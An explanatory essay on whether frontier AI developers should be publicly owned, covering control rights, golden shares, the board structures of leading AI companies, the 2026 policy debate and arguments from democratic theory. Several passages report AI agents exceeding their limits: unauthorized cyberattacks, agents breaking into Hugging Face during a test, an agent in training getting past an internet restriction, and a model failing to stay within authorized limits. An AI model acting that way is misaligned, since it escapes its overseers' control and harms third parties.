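# Public ownership of frontier AI: the case against private control, and the record of state ownership

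## What does it mean for the public to own a frontier AI developer?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks from instructions in ordinary language. The few companies that train them are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Today's frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

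Public ownership would put all or part of a frontier AI developer in the hands of a government or public body that holds it on behalf of the population. In nationalization, the strongest version, a national government takes majority or full ownership. People debating public ownership may mean anything from a small stake that pays dividends to a complete takeover, so it helps to ask what money the public could collect and what decisions it could make under each proposal.

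### Money and control

A share in a company usually carries cash-flow rights, which are claims on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. It usually also carries control rights, which include a vote in electing directors and, for some large shareholders, a board seat or a veto. Ordinary shares carry both in proportion, so someone with a tenth of the stock gets a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes. But companies can issue shares with extra votes or none, and several plans for public ownership of AI depend on separating cash-flow rights from control rights.

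The value of control depends on which decisions remain open. The economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on this question, observes that no contract covers everything. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long-term contract to buy its coal. The contract fixes quantity, price and quality, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem because high-ash coal costs the plant more to burn but costs the mine less to produce, and the contract permits it. The mine's owner can therefore choose which coal to supply, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal.

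Hart defines ownership of an asset as the right to decide everything about its use that the contract has not specified. He calls this a residual control right. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered low-ash coal and dismissed a manager who refused.

The same reasoning applies if a government takes the place of the power plant and an AI developer takes the place of the mine. Laws and contracts can require the developer to test a model for named dangers or to report break-ins, but they will miss some things, and whoever holds the residual rights decides those. They include things that nobody foresaw and things that somebody foresaw but couldn't define, such as how much computing power should go to safety research or whether one odd test result justifies a month's delay.

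The power plant cannot change its contract unless the mine agrees, but a legislature can rewrite the rules without the company's consent. A government therefore needs ownership less than the power plant does. Ownership would mostly add speed and detailed control, because an owner can give an order the same day, on a matter too minor or unusual for a statute.

Public ownership also has a drawback in Hart's account, because it gives managers less reason to look for good ideas. In a 1997 paper, Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared government-run prisons with prisons that companies run under government contract. The contracts covered food, hygiene and health care in detail but left the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff largely open. A private operator could save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, which a government that owned the prison could forbid. But a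 private warden who keeps the gains from a good idea has more reason to look for one than a public warden, who needs permission from above and may see little of the benefit. The three economists concluded that the case for private operation is weak in maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence comes first, and that private garbage collection makes sense.

It isn't obvious where frontier AI falls on that scale. Safety, like the quality of prison guards, is hard to write into a contract and tempting to economize on, which favors public ownership. But innovation matters far more in AI than in prisons, which favors private ownership. A government that bought a frontier developer would also have a problem with staff, because it would own the computers and the models but the researchers could still resign. Hart notes that buying the mine would gain the power plant little if the mine's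 manager were indispensable, because she could still demand high pay.

### A company of 100 shares

An imaginary developer has 100 shares, each with one vote, and pays out $100 million in profit every year, or $1 million a share. The founder owns 52 shares and other investors own 48, so the founder wins every vote.

Suppose a law makes every shareholder give half of their shares to a public fund, and the transferred shares lose their votes. The founder now has 26 shares, the other investors have 24 and the fund has 50. The fund collects $50 million a year but gives the public no control over the company. The founder's income is halved, but the founder has 26 of the 50 remaining votes, the same 52% as before.

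Even the fund's financial return is less secure than it may seem. Hart points out that an investor who holds only a share of future profits depends on the manager, who can pay herself a large salary or reinvest everything and pay no dividend. An AI developer would have a legitimate reason to put all its earnings into data centers, and the fund would then receive no cash until it sold its shares.

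Suppose instead that the government owns only one share, bought from one of the investors, and that the company may not release a new model without the government's consent. A share with a special right like this is called a golden share. The government collects only $1 million of the $100 million, but it can stop a release that the holders of the other 99 shares all support. This right is only a veto, so the government can't use it to make the company train a safer model or to replace the chief executive.

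If the fund held half the stock with full voting rights, it could block any motion but could not pass one without the support of at least one private share. The founder and the other investors could together cast 50 votes against the fund's 50, and a motion that needs a majority would fail. With a fifty-first share, the fund could decide the vote alone.

The table lists the main forms of public ownership and what each would give the public in this company. The stake sizes are illustrative.

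| Form | What the public holds | Yearly income | What the public can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fund holding | 5 shares without votes | $5 million | Nothing |
| Golden share | 1 share with a veto | $1 million | Can block the named decisions |
| Minority stake with a board seat | 10 voting shares and one director out of nine | $10 million | Can see board papers and argue; the other directors can outvote it |
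| Half the votes | 50 voting shares | $50 million | Can block any majority vote; needs one private share to win one |
| Full nationalization | All 100 shares | $100 million | Everything that the law leaves open |
| Public option | No shares here; a separate public developer | Whatever the public developer earns or loses | Everything at the public developer, nothing at this company |

Publics outside the United States already have passive holdings in this industry through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned funds that hold financial assets for public purposes) and similar state-backed investors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), and Qatar's state fund was another major backer. Gulf News' *From data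 centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Singapore's state fund GIC held Anthropic stock worth about $15 billion at the listing price, which valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting in Singapore. That stake is about 1% of the company, far too small to decide a shareholder vote.

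A 2025 deal gave the US government a golden share in U.S. Steel, with a veto over some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that advocates want the same for AI companies, with a veto that applies when public safety is under threat. Venture capital investors have used a related device for years. Hart describes contracts that leave the entrepreneur in charge while a start-up does well, but give investors control if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A safety veto would instead depend on whether a model threatens the public, which is harder to verify than earnings. People will argue about it, most of all when a release is at stake.

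A board seat gives its holder information about the company and a say in its decisions. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) supports a limited public stake but advises governments to avoid board seats, or else to give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial task. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, by contrast, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, along with its voting rights and equal representation on each board, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026).

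A public option leaves existing companies in private hands. Kim models public control of AI infrastructure on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US government's regional power producer. Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and later created the authority. An AI version would train or run models itself, in competition with private developers.

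Whatever form public ownership takes, a fund can divide its cash among all citizens, but under the current proposals an official, fund manager or commission casts the votes. The Sanders bill gives them to a commission of seven, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). "Public control" in this debate nearly always means control by a small body that answers to the public through one or two intermediate steps.

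### Control without ownership

A government can also gain control of a company while owning none of it. In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains more say over private developers through contracts, rules and vetoes. The researchers who proposed the term expected the US government to do this as its security worries grew, but they were careful not to recommend it. Their list of possible measures starts with closer monitoring of a developer's daily operations. Stronger measures include limiting who may buy the company's services, rationing its computing power and restricting what its researchers may publish. The most extreme is requiring key staff to work for the state. The list also includes buying shares, but the government can gain substantial control without doing so.

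These researchers argue that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. The US government cares about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping advanced technology from China, and much less about how a company sells its products to offices and households. It can get the control it wants through targeted measures. Full ownership would be very expensive and would meet fierce resistance. Some of the parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI laboratories are tightly integrated with the rest of the business, so the government would end up buying a great deal it has no use for.

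That reasoning fits a government that sees AI as one security problem among several. If officials came to believe that a company was close to building something that could overpower any rival state or escape everyone's control, the price of the shares would seem a minor obstacle. The researchers concede that full nationalization could then happen, but they expect it only as a last resort, after the government has spent some years trying cheaper measures.

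In Hart's terms, soft nationalization shrinks the residual. Each rule takes a decision away from the owner, and the company keeps the decisions that the rules don't cover. A general power to stop training or releases would take away the largest decision. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on November 30, 2026 that the government should have that power. It would work like a golden share in every frontier developer, but it would be based on a statute instead of shares. It is unclear whether a legislature can act in time. Amodei had published his first essay on slowing AI development eleven weeks earlier, and Axios found no new laws since then and no real enforcement.

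Some writers use "nationalization" for all of this. Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, counting subsidies, government purchasing, export controls and security vetoes as well as equity stakes. Under the narrower definition above, only the equity stakes are ownership, and a small stake doesn't amount to nationalization. The broader usage has some justification, since a veto can matter more than a block of shares, but it makes it easy to lose track of which rights have changed hands.

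### The debate up to December 2026

In 2023 Charles Jennings, a former AI company chief executive, called for the United States to nationalize parts of AI. The debate intensified in 2026. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, AP reported. In May two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, made a case for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee. Sanders announced his plan on June 1. Within days, news broke of preliminary talks between senior officials and AI companies about ceding shares to the government, and President Trump said that such an arrangement "almost becomes a partnership with the American public," according to a June Reuters column. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18 (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart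 Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*; Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, published the same day). Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake, as relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

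On October 30 the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further than any of these proposals and called for taking the whole industry out of private hands (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). Four days later the Democrats won both houses of Congress (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). The demands that followed were mostly for limits on AI, and hardly any were for shares in it. One congresswoman called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human abilities (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). By December 4 the leading proposals in AP's account were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and "kill switches," and Sanders himself was pressing for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Trump said in late November that he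 was open to a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, but Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described the 5% plan only as something Altman had discussed, and the government holdings that CBS News named in December include no frontier developer. The new Congress will have 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), fewer than the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a veto. Trump has spoken more warmly of government stakes than of binding rules, but nothing he has said suggests that he would sign a bill putting half of the industry in public hands.

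## Who decides about frontier AI today?

Proposals for public ownership rest on the claim that a few people make the important decisions about frontier AI and that almost nobody outside their companies can overrule them. Some of those people also object to such concentration of power. When OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, Altman argued in a post that AI should not be in the hands of a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The companies' boards of directors are a good place to start checking whether power is already this concentrated, because they hire chief executives and can fire them.

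### Who controls the boards

Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which took it over in February 2026 and listed its own shares on June 12. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Before the listing, Musk had about 85% of the votes and owned around 94% of the Class B shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) estimated that he would have 82.3% of the votes afterwards if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares on offer. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did. The sale raised $85.7 billion and reduced Musk's share of the vote by less than three percentage points. At the end of June he owned 48.4% of the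 stock, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026).

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can sometimes sue him. A Tesla investor with nine shares challenged Musk's 2018 pay package in court and won, although an appeal later reversed the result. SpaceX has made such a suit very hard to bring. Mint reports that shareholders need at least 3% of the stock between them to sue, and that an arbitration rule stops them from joining in a class action. When Musk disclosed his stake, 3% of SpaceX was worth more than $55 billion. Nobody can remove Musk from SpaceX, although he told Tesla investors in 2025 that he wanted enough control there to keep the company on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy."

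Google and Meta adopted the same design earlier, giving their founders shares with extra votes before going public. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% at Meta, according to the companies' 2025 filings. Zuckerberg can therefore choose Meta's whole board alone, while Page and Brin must agree with each other to choose Alphabet's. Shareholders in both companies have had more room to sue than SpaceX's, but they have achieved little by voting. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

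Anthropic has a more elaborate structure, with two bodies above the ordinary shareholders. Anthropic set up the first, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023 and describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The second is Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. It also holds a single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and so lets it choose the other three directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders cannot outvote either body.

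Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four people can direct the 50.1%. The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Their holdings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. That was roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the listing price and valuation. The 50.1% also stays fixed however many shares Anthropic issues or the founders sell, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's reporting.

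It isn't clear which of the two bodies would win a serious dispute. The trust's four directors are a majority of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to persuade those directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. Anthropic's other employees hold a further class of shares with votes on a narrow set of issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the company's listing documents that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while the founders or the staff go along with it.

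The trust would become the dominant body if the founders left. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Anthropic presents the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body. The public does not elect the trustees, and under the original design, sitting trustees choose new ones.

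OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and reorganized in October 2025 into a for-profit company under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation would appoint all of the company's directors and could replace them at any time. The foundation then held about 26% of the stock. OpenAI has since sold new shares to investors, which dilutes existing holders, but the right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of the stake. An AP story carried by WPXI, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, describes the company as only "technically" under the nonprofit's control. The qualifier is apt because, when the structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee.

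| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | Voting power | Stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors (October 2025) | Filed confidentially in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with four of seven seats | Founders have 50.1% on general matters (November 2026) | November 19, 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | A little over 50% (2025) | 2004 |
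| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | 2012 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | 82.3% (June 2026) | June 12, 2026 |

The 2026 listings of Anthropic and SpaceX brought in public shareholders without giving them control. Anthropic created Founder LLC for its listing, which makes the founders' majority more secure than ordinary shares would have. Nasdaq counts both companies as controlled companies, which lets them skip some normal rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

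Listing does let anyone read about the company's debts, its computing contracts and the voting rules above, and lying to investors about them is illegal. In an interview with AP, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, presented that scrutiny as an advantage of going public.

The people in the table's second column, together with Anthropic's founders, number about two dozen: one at SpaceX, one at Meta, two at Alphabet, seven founders and five trustees at Anthropic, and the eight directors with whom the OpenAI Foundation started. Their power is limited in one respect, because researchers who can resign together also have power. OpenAI's previous board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Company filings don't list this power, and the researchers who hold it are also a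 small group that voters did not choose.

### Three decisions of 2026

The directors and executives have used their powers in ways that affect people far outside their companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to safeguards as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

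Under the policy's earlier rules, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. The trust could object, and it could remove directors later, but it had no vote on the changes. No regulator had to approve them either. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons for any material change. Under that law, the state could have sought a fine if Anthropic had broken its pledge while the pledge was in force, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from deleting the pledge.

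A serious argument for the deletion is that if one developer stops and the others carry on, the most advanced systems will belong to companies that were less worried about safety. thezvi finds the same position in Anthropic's listing documents, where the company will let outside evaluators in but won't slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, though, that on the day of the listing Amodei promised Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that business and political pressure would not move it. This promise is close to the old pledge but has less force, because Amodei made it in a message to the public rather than in a formal policy, and the company was able to withdraw even the formal pledge.

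OpenAI made a cautious decision about its GPT-6 Astra model. On September 1, it placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

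Under OpenAI's framework, as published in 2025, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. One further check exists because of outside pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, and a safety committee of the foundation kept the power to halt a release, which it could have used to stop Astra altogether.

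However, nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the list of testers. Most people would probably agree that such a tool should not go to everyone, but in choosing the testers, OpenAI also chooses who can protect themselves first, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers is also very good at finding weaknesses before criminals do. A hospital network or a foreign central bank that OpenAI leaves out has no one to appeal to.

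The third case is a series of halts at OpenAI. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On September 20, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and most practical use of its most capable models. By the end of the month, it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters story that month (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

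These halts count in favor of private control. They were costly, and OpenAI made them while it was preparing to sell shares and competing with Anthropic for customers. They also took days or weeks, which is faster than a legislature usually moves. Yet no US statute required any of them, and OpenAI kept the decision on when to resume, saying it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards. If its managers had judged the September incident minor and carried on, the foundation could have intervened and a federal official could have asked them to stop, but it is hard to name an official who could have immediately ordered them to. Two months later, Amodei suggested that the government should have such a power, which implies that it did not.

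### What limits these companies

A company that fully controls its own models may still decide little about AI as a whole if others can quickly offer what it withholds. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of how capable AI models are. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. No company has dominated the frontier nearly as much as Standard Oil dominated American oil refining. A customer who dislikes one developer's terms can usually find a comparable model elsewhere.

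However, the lead can change often even when few companies compete. If two companies overtook each other every month, those two would still make all the decisions. The cost of entry suggests that the field will stay small. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Few companies could raise that much, and few governments could do so easily.

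The rivals also depend on one another. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a data center in Tennessee, although SpaceX's own models compete with Claude. Google's parent company holds more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock and bought more in a private sale at the time of the listing. A company that rents its rival's computers, or owns a large part of its rival, has some reason not to compete with it as hard as it can. But these ties don't make the developers a cartel, and a large investment need not give the investor a say in the company. Anthropic, for example, has a separate class of stock for strategic partners that carries almost no votes.

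Competition also restrains some decisions much better than others. If a developer charges too much or refuses harmless requests, its customers leave. But competitors can't take back a dangerous model once a developer has released it, and if a developer withholds a dangerous capability, a rival may release the same thing a few months later. With five developers, the least cautious may therefore decide when a capability becomes available to the world. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is an example of this pressure from rivals.

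Open-weight models make the effect stronger. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. In 2026 the best of them trailed the leading closed models by about four months. For most purposes this limits the big companies' power, because a school or small country that they refuse to serve can run a model that is only a few months behind for the price of the hardware. It also means that OpenAI's list of testers may matter for only a short time. However, four months is an average over many kinds of task, and the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. Companies, often Chinese ones, also usually train the open-weight models and decide whether to publish them. After publication nobody controls the model, including any government that had bought shares in the developer.

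Governments already have some power over frontier AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. This gives it a real veto from outside the company, which applies to American companies even if Europeans own no shares in them, but only in the European market. The Commission could keep Astra from customers in Paris but couldn't stop OpenAI from training it in the United States or giving it to customers there. A power over sales also does little about incidents like those that led OpenAI to halt its work, which took place during tests and training, before the models had any customers.

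Courts are another check, though they mostly act late and only for people with standing to sue. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing developer, asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's change into a for-profit business. A ruling for him would have changed who controls a leading developer. The case ended in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, according to WPXI. Musk was able to bring the case as an early donor to OpenAI, but an ordinary ChatGPT user would have had no such claim.

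The US government's most effective restraint on frontier AI companies may be the informal request. OpenAI reportedly delayed its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 because the government asked it to. A company with federal contracts, regulators to satisfy and an upcoming stock market listing has good reasons to agree, so people outside the company can have some influence over these decisions. But a request has no legal force, and a company can refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on military use of its models. Officials who make requests in private also don't have to publish their reasons or defend them in court. The request to OpenAI gave officials influence over the release without giving voters any more say in it.

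## Why might private control be wrong even if the companies behave well?

Most complaints about AI companies concern their conduct, and a company can answer them by behaving better. The authority argument would apply even to a developer that had never made a bad decision, because it is about who has the right to decide. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some decisions about frontier AI greatly affect nearly everyone.
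2. People should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them.
3. Private owners answer to their shareholders and not to the people affected.
4. Regulation cannot supply the missing say.
5. So the public should hold the owner's powers.

Sanders's June 2026 New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He writes that AI will affect every man, woman and child in the country, and that a handful of billionaires have developed it with "virtually no democratic input." He would give the government enough votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. He doesn't consider whether ordinary regulation would be enough, so he leaves the fourth premise undefended. He also argues that the public has earned a share of the wealth because companies built AI from its books, code and conversations. But someone could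 accept that claim about who deserves the money and still leave every decision to the present owners.

Ackerman argues in his October column that outsiders can't tell whether laboratory staff are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. In his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing. He opens with a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he describes it, the bill would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a company that would have to obey the rule is promoting this one.

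Others each defend one part of the argument. The Nation's *The Great AI Grift* describes an industry that takes public land and tax money but would rather hoard control than share it. The physicist Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build AI beyond human abilities, instead of leaving the outcome to a race between companies and nations. Even Altman has some sympathy with the conclusion. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) were a government project, though he added that this didn't seem very likely.

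### Who is affected, and who should vote?

Political philosophers call the second premise the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity, but it is harder to say who is affected than to state the principle.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision could affect, which for most decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The patients of any hospital that criminals attack with the model are affected only if the company releases it. Nobody can therefore list the people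 who are actually affected until the company has decided, and by then it is too late to give them a vote.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that this broad reading is the only coherent one, but adds that philosophers can then no longer use the principle to decide who belongs in an electorate. Asking the whole world about a town's parking rules would be absurd, but the broad reading is less absurd for the release of a frontier model, which could affect people on every continent.

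Critics can still reply that many private decisions affect nearly everyone. A drug company that stops looking for new antibiotics affects most people who will ever need surgery, yet few would give the public a vote on its research budget. One answer is that AI decisions can be harder to reverse. Another company can restart the antibiotic research, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A second answer is that the public does have a say over drugs, because the law limits which ones a company may sell. That supports the idea that affected people deserve a say, but also suggests that they can have one without owning the company.

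How much AI will affect people is partly a matter of forecasts, so it matters a great deal how the all-affected principle treats uncertain effects. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask in *The All Affected Principle* whether it should give a say to people whom a decision will actually affect, will probably affect or might possibly affect. Ackerman reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A principle that covered only probable effects would ignore a 10% chance. That seems wrong, because a factory with even a 1% chance of killing the whole town would give its neighbors a strong claim to be heard.

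Forecasts of this kind can also be badly wrong, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their products' power. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly complain if the public wants part of their companies. That's a fair point against those executives, but it doesn't show that their predictions are right.

American ownership fits the all-affected principle poorly. Sanders wants the American people to decide, and they are about 4% of the world's population. Fung and Gray describe people whose interests a foreign democracy profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to influence it. Moving control from about two dozen people to the American electorate would be a real gain because it would include far more of those affected, but it could still leave foreigners worse off. A hospital in Nairobi is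 a potential customer for OpenAI, whereas a government that owned OpenAI might use access to its models as leverage over other countries. This objection doesn't justify private control, since the present owners don't answer to foreigners either. It does mean that no national government can claim to represent everyone affected.

Another objection to public control is that voters know too little. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl accepted in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that competence can justify authority. A patient leaves the technique to the surgeon but still decides whether to have the operation, and supporters of public control want a say in decisions of that kind. Engineers know best how likely a model is to escape its restrictions, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept in return for earlier medical advances. Expertise didn't settle what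 the experts themselves should do, either. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, while Hubinger stayed despite his own estimate.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* offers a better version of this objection, which is that no central body knows enough, whether voters or specialists run it. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and officials who had to approve each new approach might have stopped them. That is a good reason to leave most decisions about AI to companies. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, so the argument is much weaker for the few decisions that could do irreversible harm.

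### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, which explains why good behavior by the companies might not be enough. His example is a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order. On the more familiar account, in which people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, this slave is free, which seems absurd.

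Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave knows it. The slave flatters him, keeps quiet about complaints and guesses what he would like, so the master controls him without doing anything. In the Prospect interview *Just freedom Philip Pettit and the republican idea of liberty*, Pettit says that nobody can be free under another person's thumb, even if that person is really nice. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Romans, who thought a slave lacked liberty however much latitude the master allowed.

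For Pettit, a slave has a complaint even against a master of proven good character, because everything the slave enjoys depends on the master's goodwill, which the slave has no right to demand. The complaint holds even though such a master is unlikely to turn cruel.

Pettit calls this condition domination, and he calls its absence freedom as non-domination. By his definition, which Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Hamilton applies this to the algorithms behind online advertising. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring changes his behavior before anyone has interfered with him, by using a private browser window so that ads for rings won't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise.

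Some decisions by frontier developers fit the definition well, such as OpenAI's choice of who may use the full version of Astra. A developer can also withdraw a model that a small business depends on, or change the answers it gives millions of people. Accidents fit less well, because Pettit counts worsening someone's choices as interference only if it is more or less intentional. If an AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a bank's computers, nobody would have intended the serious harm to customers, so the all-affected principle covers that case better.

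In Pettit's terms, Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires, OpenAI's costly pauses and Anthropic's decision to set up its trust are all the acts of a kind master. The third premise, as usually stated, is slightly wrong, since Anthropic's trustees don't answer to shareholders, and neither does a founder who can outvote them. But the argument depends only on whether they answer to the people affected, and none of them does.

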